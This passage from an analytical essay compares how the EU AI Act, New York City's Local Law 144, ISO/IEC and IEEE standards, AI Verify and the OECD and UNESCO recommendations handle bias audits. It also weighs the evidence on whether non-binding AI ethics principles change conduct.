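Article 10 requires a provider that trains a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

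Other parts of the Act require measurement. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Under Annex IV, their technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Unlike Local Law 144 and the two recommendations, the Act therefore requires both a metric and a threshold, but the provider chooses them.

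The developer of the hiring tool could choose a test that the tool passes, such as equal true positive rates. A regulator could object that the metric does not suit the purpose, but the Act contains no formula to settle the dispute.

Because Article 10 focuses on data, it also detects different problems from Local Law 144. In one version of the hiring example, earlier managers had failed to recognise half of the capable people in group B. A proper examination under Article 10 should look for such errors in the training data, while an impact ratio would show a gap but not its cause. In the warehouse example with exact estimates, the data may be faultless, and the gap between men and women comes from the 40-kilogram requirement. An impact ratio of 0.33 would reveal that gap, but an examination of the data might miss it.

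#### Why the Act leaves the metric to standards

EU product law has worked this way since the 1980s. Legislators state the essential requirements, and standards bodies write the technical details in "harmonised standards". Companies do not have to follow these standards, but if they do, authorities presume that they meet the requirements the standards cover. This suits a law that covers both medical devices and hiring software, because standards bodies can write separate details for each and update them more easily than legislators can amend the law.

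The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing prEN 18283, a draft standard on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Developers can use the draft as guidance, but they get the legal presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has cited the final standard in the EU's Official Journal. If the final standard lists several metrics and requires providers to justify their choice, the developer of the hiring tool could still choose the true positive rate.

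The Commission had originally asked for the standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. Largely because of this delay, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Article 10 therefore has no compliance record to compare with New York's.

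Once the duties apply, providers of hiring software will generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Authorities can demand their documentation and data, order them to correct or withdraw a system, and fine them up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider could lose the right to sell a tool in the EU because of bias, which cannot happen under Local Law 144. However, somebody would first have to show that the provider had breached one of the Act's general requirements.

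### International standards and AI Verify

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, have published two documents that deal directly with bias. One of them, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), explains how bias can come from people's assumptions, from data and from engineering decisions. It also describes optional metrics, such as equal selection rates and equal true positive rates, but sets no threshold for them. "TR" stands for technical report, a type of document that gives information and contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it or breach it.

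ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, is mainly a procedure for reducing bias. It covers systems that sort cases into classes or predict a quantity, so it would apply to the warehouse software, which predicts how many kilograms a person can lift. To reduce bias, developers can give some training records more weight, change how the model learns, or adjust its outputs afterwards. The document addresses "unwanted" bias but sets no general threshold for it, so someone has to decide which differences count, as with the OECD's "harmful bias".

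IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, also offers a procedure, but it does not prescribe one metric or a universal threshold. An organisation keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias throughout a system's life. It identifies the people the system affects, checks how well the data represents them, assesses the risks and watches for changes after launch. It also records the uses for which it has validated the system. If the logistics company began to use its lifting software to screen office staff, the profile would show that nobody had tested the software for that purpose.

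The Singapore government launched AI Verify in 2022 and later released it as open-source software. Companies answer questions about how they manage a system and then run technical tests, including tests of fairness. They supply the model and the test data, specify the groups to compare, and choose from several metrics with the help of a decision tree. They decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The government states that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is free of bias.

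The table compares these texts by the components of a bias audit.

| Component | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC documents | IEEE 7003 | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and use | Some hiring and promotion software | Listed high-risk uses | User decides | User decides and records | User decides |
| Groups | Sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations | Provider decides | User decides | User identifies | User decides |
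| Metric | Impact ratio | Provider decides and documents | Menu | User decides | Menu, with software to calculate |
| Threshold | None | Provider sets in advance | None fixed | None fixed | User decides |
| Data and access | Data from real use, with exceptions | Data quality duties; authorities can demand data | Guidance | Records of data and decisions | User supplies model and data |
| Independence | Outside auditor | Usually self-assessment for hiring | Not required | Not required | Not required |
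| Consequences | Fines for a missing audit, not for a low ratio | Correction, withdrawal or fines | None | None | None |

The developer of the hiring tool could combine them by choosing a metric from TR 24027, calculating it with AI Verify, reducing the gap with a technique from TS 12791, and recording its decisions as IEEE 7003 suggests. This would prepare it well for the AI Act, but another developer could follow the same steps just as carefully with a different metric and reach the opposite result.

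### Fixed metrics and discretion

Critics of fixed metrics argue that companies will improve the number and neglect everything else. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 provide some support for this. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the groups the law requires, although auditors were free to add age or disability. Nine of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target they had to address for their clients, even though the law doesn't mention it.

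An employer can also improve the published number without changing how many people it hires from each group. Suppose the hiring tool becomes more lenient and passes 900 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 750 of the 1,000 from group B. The impact ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.83. A manager reads the remaining applications and hires 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, as before. The law requires an audit of the software but not of the manager's decisions, so the employer can publish 0.83 while the ratio for the whole process is still 0.40.

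Supporters of a fixed metric can reply that even a flawed number gives outsiders something to dispute. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random test scores, the impossible ratios and the missing applicants because employers had to publish their audits in roughly the same form. Nobody could do the same with two of UNESCO's impact assessments if the teams had chosen different notions of fairness and kept the forms private.

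But disputing a number takes time and skill. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits and noticed employers replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address. A rejected applicant is unlikely to do any of this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public archive, a standard format and the preservation of old audits.

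The reply is still stronger than the objection, because most of the failures in New York came from choices the city left open. Employers could decide whether the law applied to them, auditors could invent test data, and companies could merge results from unrelated jobs. A free choice of metric would not have solved any of these problems, and it would have made the audits harder to compare. The metric's narrowness is a drawback, but a legislator could reduce it by requiring more than one number. If the employer with the lenient tool also had to publish the impact ratio for the whole hiring process, its audit would show both the 0.83 and the 0.40.

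## Does the missing method make the principles ineffective?

Employers in New York who use certain hiring software have to publish numbers that outsiders can dispute. The OECD and UNESCO ask for no such numbers, and several critics of AI ethics argue that principles of this kind change little. Applied to bias, their argument has four steps:

1. A norm constrains conduct only if someone can tell whether people have followed it.
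2. Nobody can tell from the OECD and UNESCO texts whether an AI system meets their provisions on bias.
3. No tool or law attached to the texts fills this gap.
4. The texts therefore do not constrain conduct on bias, and they may let organisations claim compliance cheaply.

No critic puts the argument in exactly this form, but each step has its defenders.

### The critics

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine. At least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI by then, and reviewers had noticed how closely these resembled the principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm. Mittelstadt argued that medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

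- a common aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history that has made clear what a good doctor does
- proven ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing boards
- courts and professional bodies that can punish negligence

Without clear and enforceable obligations, Mittelstadt wrote, signing up to a code "costs developers nothing" and can improve their reputation at once.

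Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of guidelines, including the OECD's, and asked whether they affect the decisions of people who work on AI. The answer was "No, most often not", mainly because people who ignore the guidelines face few consequences. Seventeen of the 21 discussed fairness. Only two, neither of them the OECD's, contained any technical explanation of how to carry out their principles.

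In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) called such principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. By "isolated", Munn meant that developers learn and work in places that mostly ignore ethics. Munn also considered them dangerous, because they take money and expertise away from more useful work such as auditing.

More recent critics address the OECD or UNESCO by name. Cupać concludes that general statements about fairness are unlikely to lead to practical measures without detailed instructions. According to *What is Ethical* (2025), a paper on AI in higher education, countries have adopted UNESCO's Recommendation inconsistently because nobody can enforce it nationally. The paper also says that the OECD's principles lack workable mechanisms for particular sectors. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, analysed 13 international documents,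 including both recommendations. They write that the non-binding status of such texts limits their practical effect, and call for technical standards, benchmarks and metrology, the science of measurement.

Cupać and Golpayegani and colleagues studied the wording of documents. Their conclusions about practice are reasonable predictions, but neither study observed what companies did.

### Vague norms that work

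A norm plausibly needs some way of being checked, but the check need not be a measurement. The law of negligence works without measuring "reasonable care" because courts decide case by case what it means.

Medical ethics works in a similar way. Mittelstadt notes that doctors rarely reason directly from high-level principles when treating a patient. They follow hospital policies and earlier cases, which others have worked out with the principles in mind. Medicine's principles are about as vague as the OECD's, so Mittelstadt's comparison is mainly an argument that vague principles can guide conduct if an institution gives somebody the authority to apply them to particular cases.

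Professional bodies are poorly placed to enforce the two recommendations. The main engineering associations can do little more than expel a member, who can then carry on working because software developers generally don't need a licence. A judge deciding whether an employer acted reasonably might treat the OECD's text as evidence of what responsible companies do, but could not enforce the text itself.

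The National Contact Points, which hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, are probably the bodies best placed to develop the missing audit method case by case. If they published statements on 20 cases about hiring software, a company's lawyers could learn from them that an employer should at least compare results for men and women. But those statements are not binding, and one country's office does not have to follow another's reasoning. UNESCO's Recommendation sets up no comparable office.

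A norm can also influence people who want to follow it, even if nobody checks. A manager at the logistics company might read paragraph 29 of UNESCO's Recommendation, compare the pass rates of men and women for the first time, and lower the lifting requirement. Mittelstadt saw some hope in protests by Google employees against their company's projects, but warned that people who put the public interest before their employer's often suffer serious consequences.

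A check is therefore much more necessary for reluctant organisations than for willing ones. But willing organisations still need guidance on which technique to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that some protected groups may end up worse off when people choose fairness techniques without coordination.

For example, a bank might equalise loan approval rates by lending to 100 more people from a disadvantaged group. Suppose 60 of them repay and each gain 50 points on their credit scores, while 40 default and each lose 100. The group gains 3,000 points and loses 4,000, so the new borrowers' scores fall by 10 points on average. The approval rates are now equal, but 40 of the people the bank meant to help will find it harder to borrow again. The bank could not have predicted this from a principle of fairness alone.

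### Violations that need no metric

Even without an audit method, people can sometimes tell that a system fails to meet the provisions on bias. As Cupać recounts, Amazon had to abandon an experimental hiring tool in 2018 because it marked down CVs that mentioned women's organisations. People can see that such a tool fails to respect non-discrimination without choosing between selection rates and true positive rates. The same is true if the logistics company keeps using software that it knows underestimates women's strength by 5 kilograms.

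However, clear cases like these do not show that the recommendations constrain anyone. Amazon dropped its tool before either text existed, so other pressures must have been enough. Discrimination law in many countries already forbids the most obvious violations, and courts can award compensation for them. The recommendations could add more where the law does not protect job applicants, but a rejected applicant there would also have nowhere to take a complaint.

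Outsiders also need the facts to recognize a violation. A woman rejected by the warehouse software cannot see the 5-kilogram error, though it may be obvious to anyone who has the data.

In the hardest cases, everyone has the facts and still disagrees, as people might about the warehouse software when its estimates are exact. Such disputes are probably more common than disputes about software that openly penalises women, because few companies would keep that software once they understood it.

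Critics of the principles disagree about how serious this difficulty is. Hagendorff counts fairness among the values that developers can most easily express mathematically, and mentions software from large technology companies that already does this. Munn calls the ease with which people treat fairness as solved "stunning", and asks who decides what is fair. Both have a point, because it is harder to decide whether an impact ratio is acceptable than to calculate it. On this point, the second step of the argument holds in a narrower form. Readers can use the texts to identify some gross violations, but not to decide how large a gap is too large.

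### Whether later tools and laws fill the gap

UNESCO's impact assessment and the OECD's due diligence guidance come from the recommendations. They make it easier to check whether a company has followed a procedure, but they let the company choose the metric and threshold for bias.

New York City's law does prescribe a metric, the impact ratio, but it comes from American employment guidelines of 1978 rather than from either text. The city council passed the law on 10 November 2021, 13 days before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. The OECD's text was already two years old but contained no formula the city could have used.

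The EU's AI Act has closer links to the OECD, but its duties on bias seem to come more from EU law. Golpayegani and colleagues say the Act's approach was inspired by existing health and safety rules for products, which EU legislators extended to fundamental rights. They also present the Act as a response to the limited effect of non-binding texts. If that is correct, the weakness of earlier principles helped to produce a binding law, an effect their drafters probably did not intend.

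The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has written an AI treaty that requires its parties to adopt or maintain measures meant to ensure that AI activities respect equality, including gender equality. Golpayegani and colleagues report that none of the signatories had ratified it by March 2026. Governments that ratify it would still have to decide how to measure equality.

The laws also leave gaps that the OECD's voluntary guidance partly covers. OECD Watch thinks other AI laws and standards are weak on consulting affected people and on remedies, and criticises the OECD for not saying so openly. The logistics company might comply with a law on testing without ever speaking to the women it rejected. Campaigners could cite the guidance to ask for a meeting or compensation, but the company could refuse.

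### Cheap claims of compliance

"Ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using talk of ethics to look responsible while changing little. Munn gives the example of an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review Google's AI work against the company's own principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project.

Some critics think such gestures are mainly meant to prevent legislation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), written in about 2018, quotes the researcher Ben Wagner's warning that much of the ethics debate seemed to be about "private companies avoiding regulation". It concludes that states cannot leave the protection of human rights to self-regulation or soft law. Hagendorff similarly argues that companies use their own guidelines to suggest to legislators that specific laws are unnecessary.

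These criticisms apply better to codes that companies wrote for themselves than to texts that governments negotiated. The logistics company did not write UNESCO's paragraph 29 and cannot weaken it. But any company can announce that its software is "aligned with the OECD AI Principles", and it risks nothing by doing so because the principles contain no test that the software could fail. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that international bodies often use the same terms for different values. A company can therefore choose whichever meaning of "fairness" suits its product.

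A claim that vendors can make without proof also carries little information. Suppose 30 of 100 software vendors test their products for differences between groups and 70 do not. If all 100 claim to follow the OECD's principles, an employer who picks a vendor because of the claim has a 30% chance of getting a tested product. Now suppose that vendors may make the claim only after an independent auditor has confirmed the tests, and that a careless auditor wrongly approves five of the 70. The employer's chance rises to 86%, because 65 vendors that do not test can no longer make the claim, and 30 of the remaining 35 have tested their products.

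Non-binding principles may also delay laws, though they did not prevent legislation in the EU, which passed its AI Act five years after the OECD adopted its text. The concern has more support in the United Kingdom and Israel. According to the OECD's 2024 report on its AI Recommendation, the United Kingdom based a set of non-binding principles on the OECD's text and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. Israel chose a similar approach. Both governments could point to an international standard while declining to pass a general AI law. This does not prove that they would otherwise have passed one, and British employers remain subject to discrimination law.

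### Experiments and interviews on ethics codes

If principles without a method can change conduct, experiments should detect the change. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer.

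The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short stories about dilemmas at work and chose between two actions, or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or for professionals.

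One story resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat on pollution tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to build the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would have built the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who followed the news may have differed in other ways.

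The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it would probably have missed a smaller one, such as a code persuading one developer in ten to act differently. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, a difference of up to about 19 percentage points on one dilemma could easily be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment shows only that the code added little to a general appeal. The experiment is eight years old, and the six themes that the researchers took from developers' online questions did not include bias.

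Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of studies on codes and behaviour at work, which found no discernible effect from the mere existence of a code. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

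Interviews with AI developers suggest the same. According to Munn, Ville Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI. All of them considered ethics important but said their development practices did not take it into account. Five companies are a small sample, but people have little reason to invent an answer that makes them look bad.

All these studies support the critics' conclusion more than their explanation. The meta-analysis identifies enforcement as what is missing and does not address metrics. Enforcement and metrics are related, because a manager enforcing a rule on bias has to know when someone has broken it. But an employer could enforce a rule to compare the results for men and women every year without setting any limit on the gap. That rule would probably change more than an unenforced principle of fairness.

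### The OECD's 2024 report to its Council

The OECD's own evidence concerns governments. In 2024 the OECD concluded that Adherents were carrying out the Recommendation, and it based this conclusion mainly on a database of national AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites an official in each participating country or territory to report new policies in a structured survey. By January 2024 the database contained 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from Adherents. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 Adherents had one by the time of the report.

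The OECD found "progress" on the principle that covers fairness. Its examples on bias included a research workshop in France that proposed ways to measure bias in language models, a Dutch government inquiry into the causes of discrimination by AI, a British review of bias in algorithmic decisions, and an American initiative to make AI comply with existing discrimination law. The OECD described the measures on bias and human rights as "primarily non-binding", but said that Dutch public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use algorithms.

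These examples show that governments were paying attention to bias, but not that the Recommendation was the reason. The British government had planned its review before the OECD adopted the principles in May 2019. The American initiative applied decades-old statutes. Interest in AI also grew almost everywhere after 2017, so many countries would have written a strategy without the OECD's advice.

The method has other limits. Governments reported on themselves, and they had an interest in looking active. Each initiative counts as one entry in the database, regardless of how many hiring decisions it changes, if any. The OECD also sent Adherents a questionnaire in December 2023, when 46 countries had signed up, but its chart of the opportunities they saw in advanced AI is based on 17 replies, and its chart of the risks on seven.

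The answers are still informative, because some governments admitted to problems. Most reported that the principles had helped them, for instance by guiding national policy and easing cooperation with other countries. But some found it hard to turn the principles into "practical, actionable measures", which the OECD called the main challenge. Several wanted technical standards and certification, and several said that the principles might not be enough without regulation. Some of the Recommendation's signatories therefore share the critics' complaint about missing instructions.

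A better test would compare outcomes. Suppose the average impact ratio for women in hiring rose from 0.60 to 0.70 in countries that had signed up, and from 0.60 to 0.68 in similar countries that had not. The Recommendation would then account for a rise of about 0.02, and the other 0.08 would have happened anyway. Researchers cannot make this comparison because the OECD never asked governments to collect the same measure of bias. The missing method therefore makes it hard to find out both whether the principles work and whether a particular company follows them.

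### The definition of an AI system

Few soft law texts have affected binding law as directly as the OECD Recommendation, and the clearest evidence is its definition of an AI system. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty took up the new version within months.

The definition also affects bias indirectly, because it helps determine which software must meet the AI Act's duties. The warehouse software learned from past data, so the Act covers it, and its provider will have to examine the data for bias. But adopting the definition may have removed other software from the Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed the techniques that counted as AI, including expert systems, which apply rules written by people. The final Act is not meant to cover systems that only apply rules defined entirely by people. A personnel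 manager's handwritten table of points therefore probably falls outside the Act, even if it disadvantages women.

The definition therefore shows that legislators will copy the OECD's wording when it solves a problem for them, but not that the principle of fairness reduced bias anywhere.

### The 1980 privacy guidelines

Supporters of soft law have a better precedent in the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980). Like the AI principles, these guidelines were a non-binding recommendation of the OECD Council, and they were vague. The first of their eight principles begins "There should be limits to the collection of personal data", without specifying them.

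Several countries passed binding privacy laws after the OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in 1980. The link is clearest in Australia, where the preamble of the Privacy Act 1988 cites the OECD's recommendation as one reason for the law. The OECD's role is harder to isolate in Europe. Sweden, West Germany and France already had data protection laws, and the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on the subject in January 1981, four months after the guidelines. The EU built its 1995 directive on that treaty and replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018.

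This history is a serious objection to the critics' argument, because legislators made the privacy principles enforceable without a formula. The GDPR still requires organisations to limit personal data to what is "necessary", without giving a number. Data protection authorities and courts decide what that means, and companies that misjudge it can face large fines. Australia's law came eight years after the guidelines and the EU's directive 15 years after them. The OECD's AI principles are seven years old and UNESCO's Recommendation is five, so it is too early to conclude that they will never lead to similar laws on bias.

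But the privacy precedent is less encouraging for bias. A person can ask a company what data it holds about them, see that an entry is wrong and complain, but bias in the group sense does not appear in any one person's file. A woman who obtained everything the logistics company had recorded about her would learn that she failed the 40-kilogram requirement, but not how many men had passed it. Finding the bias means adding up many people's results by group, and the data protection laws that followed the 1980 guidelines can make that harder for ethnic origin.
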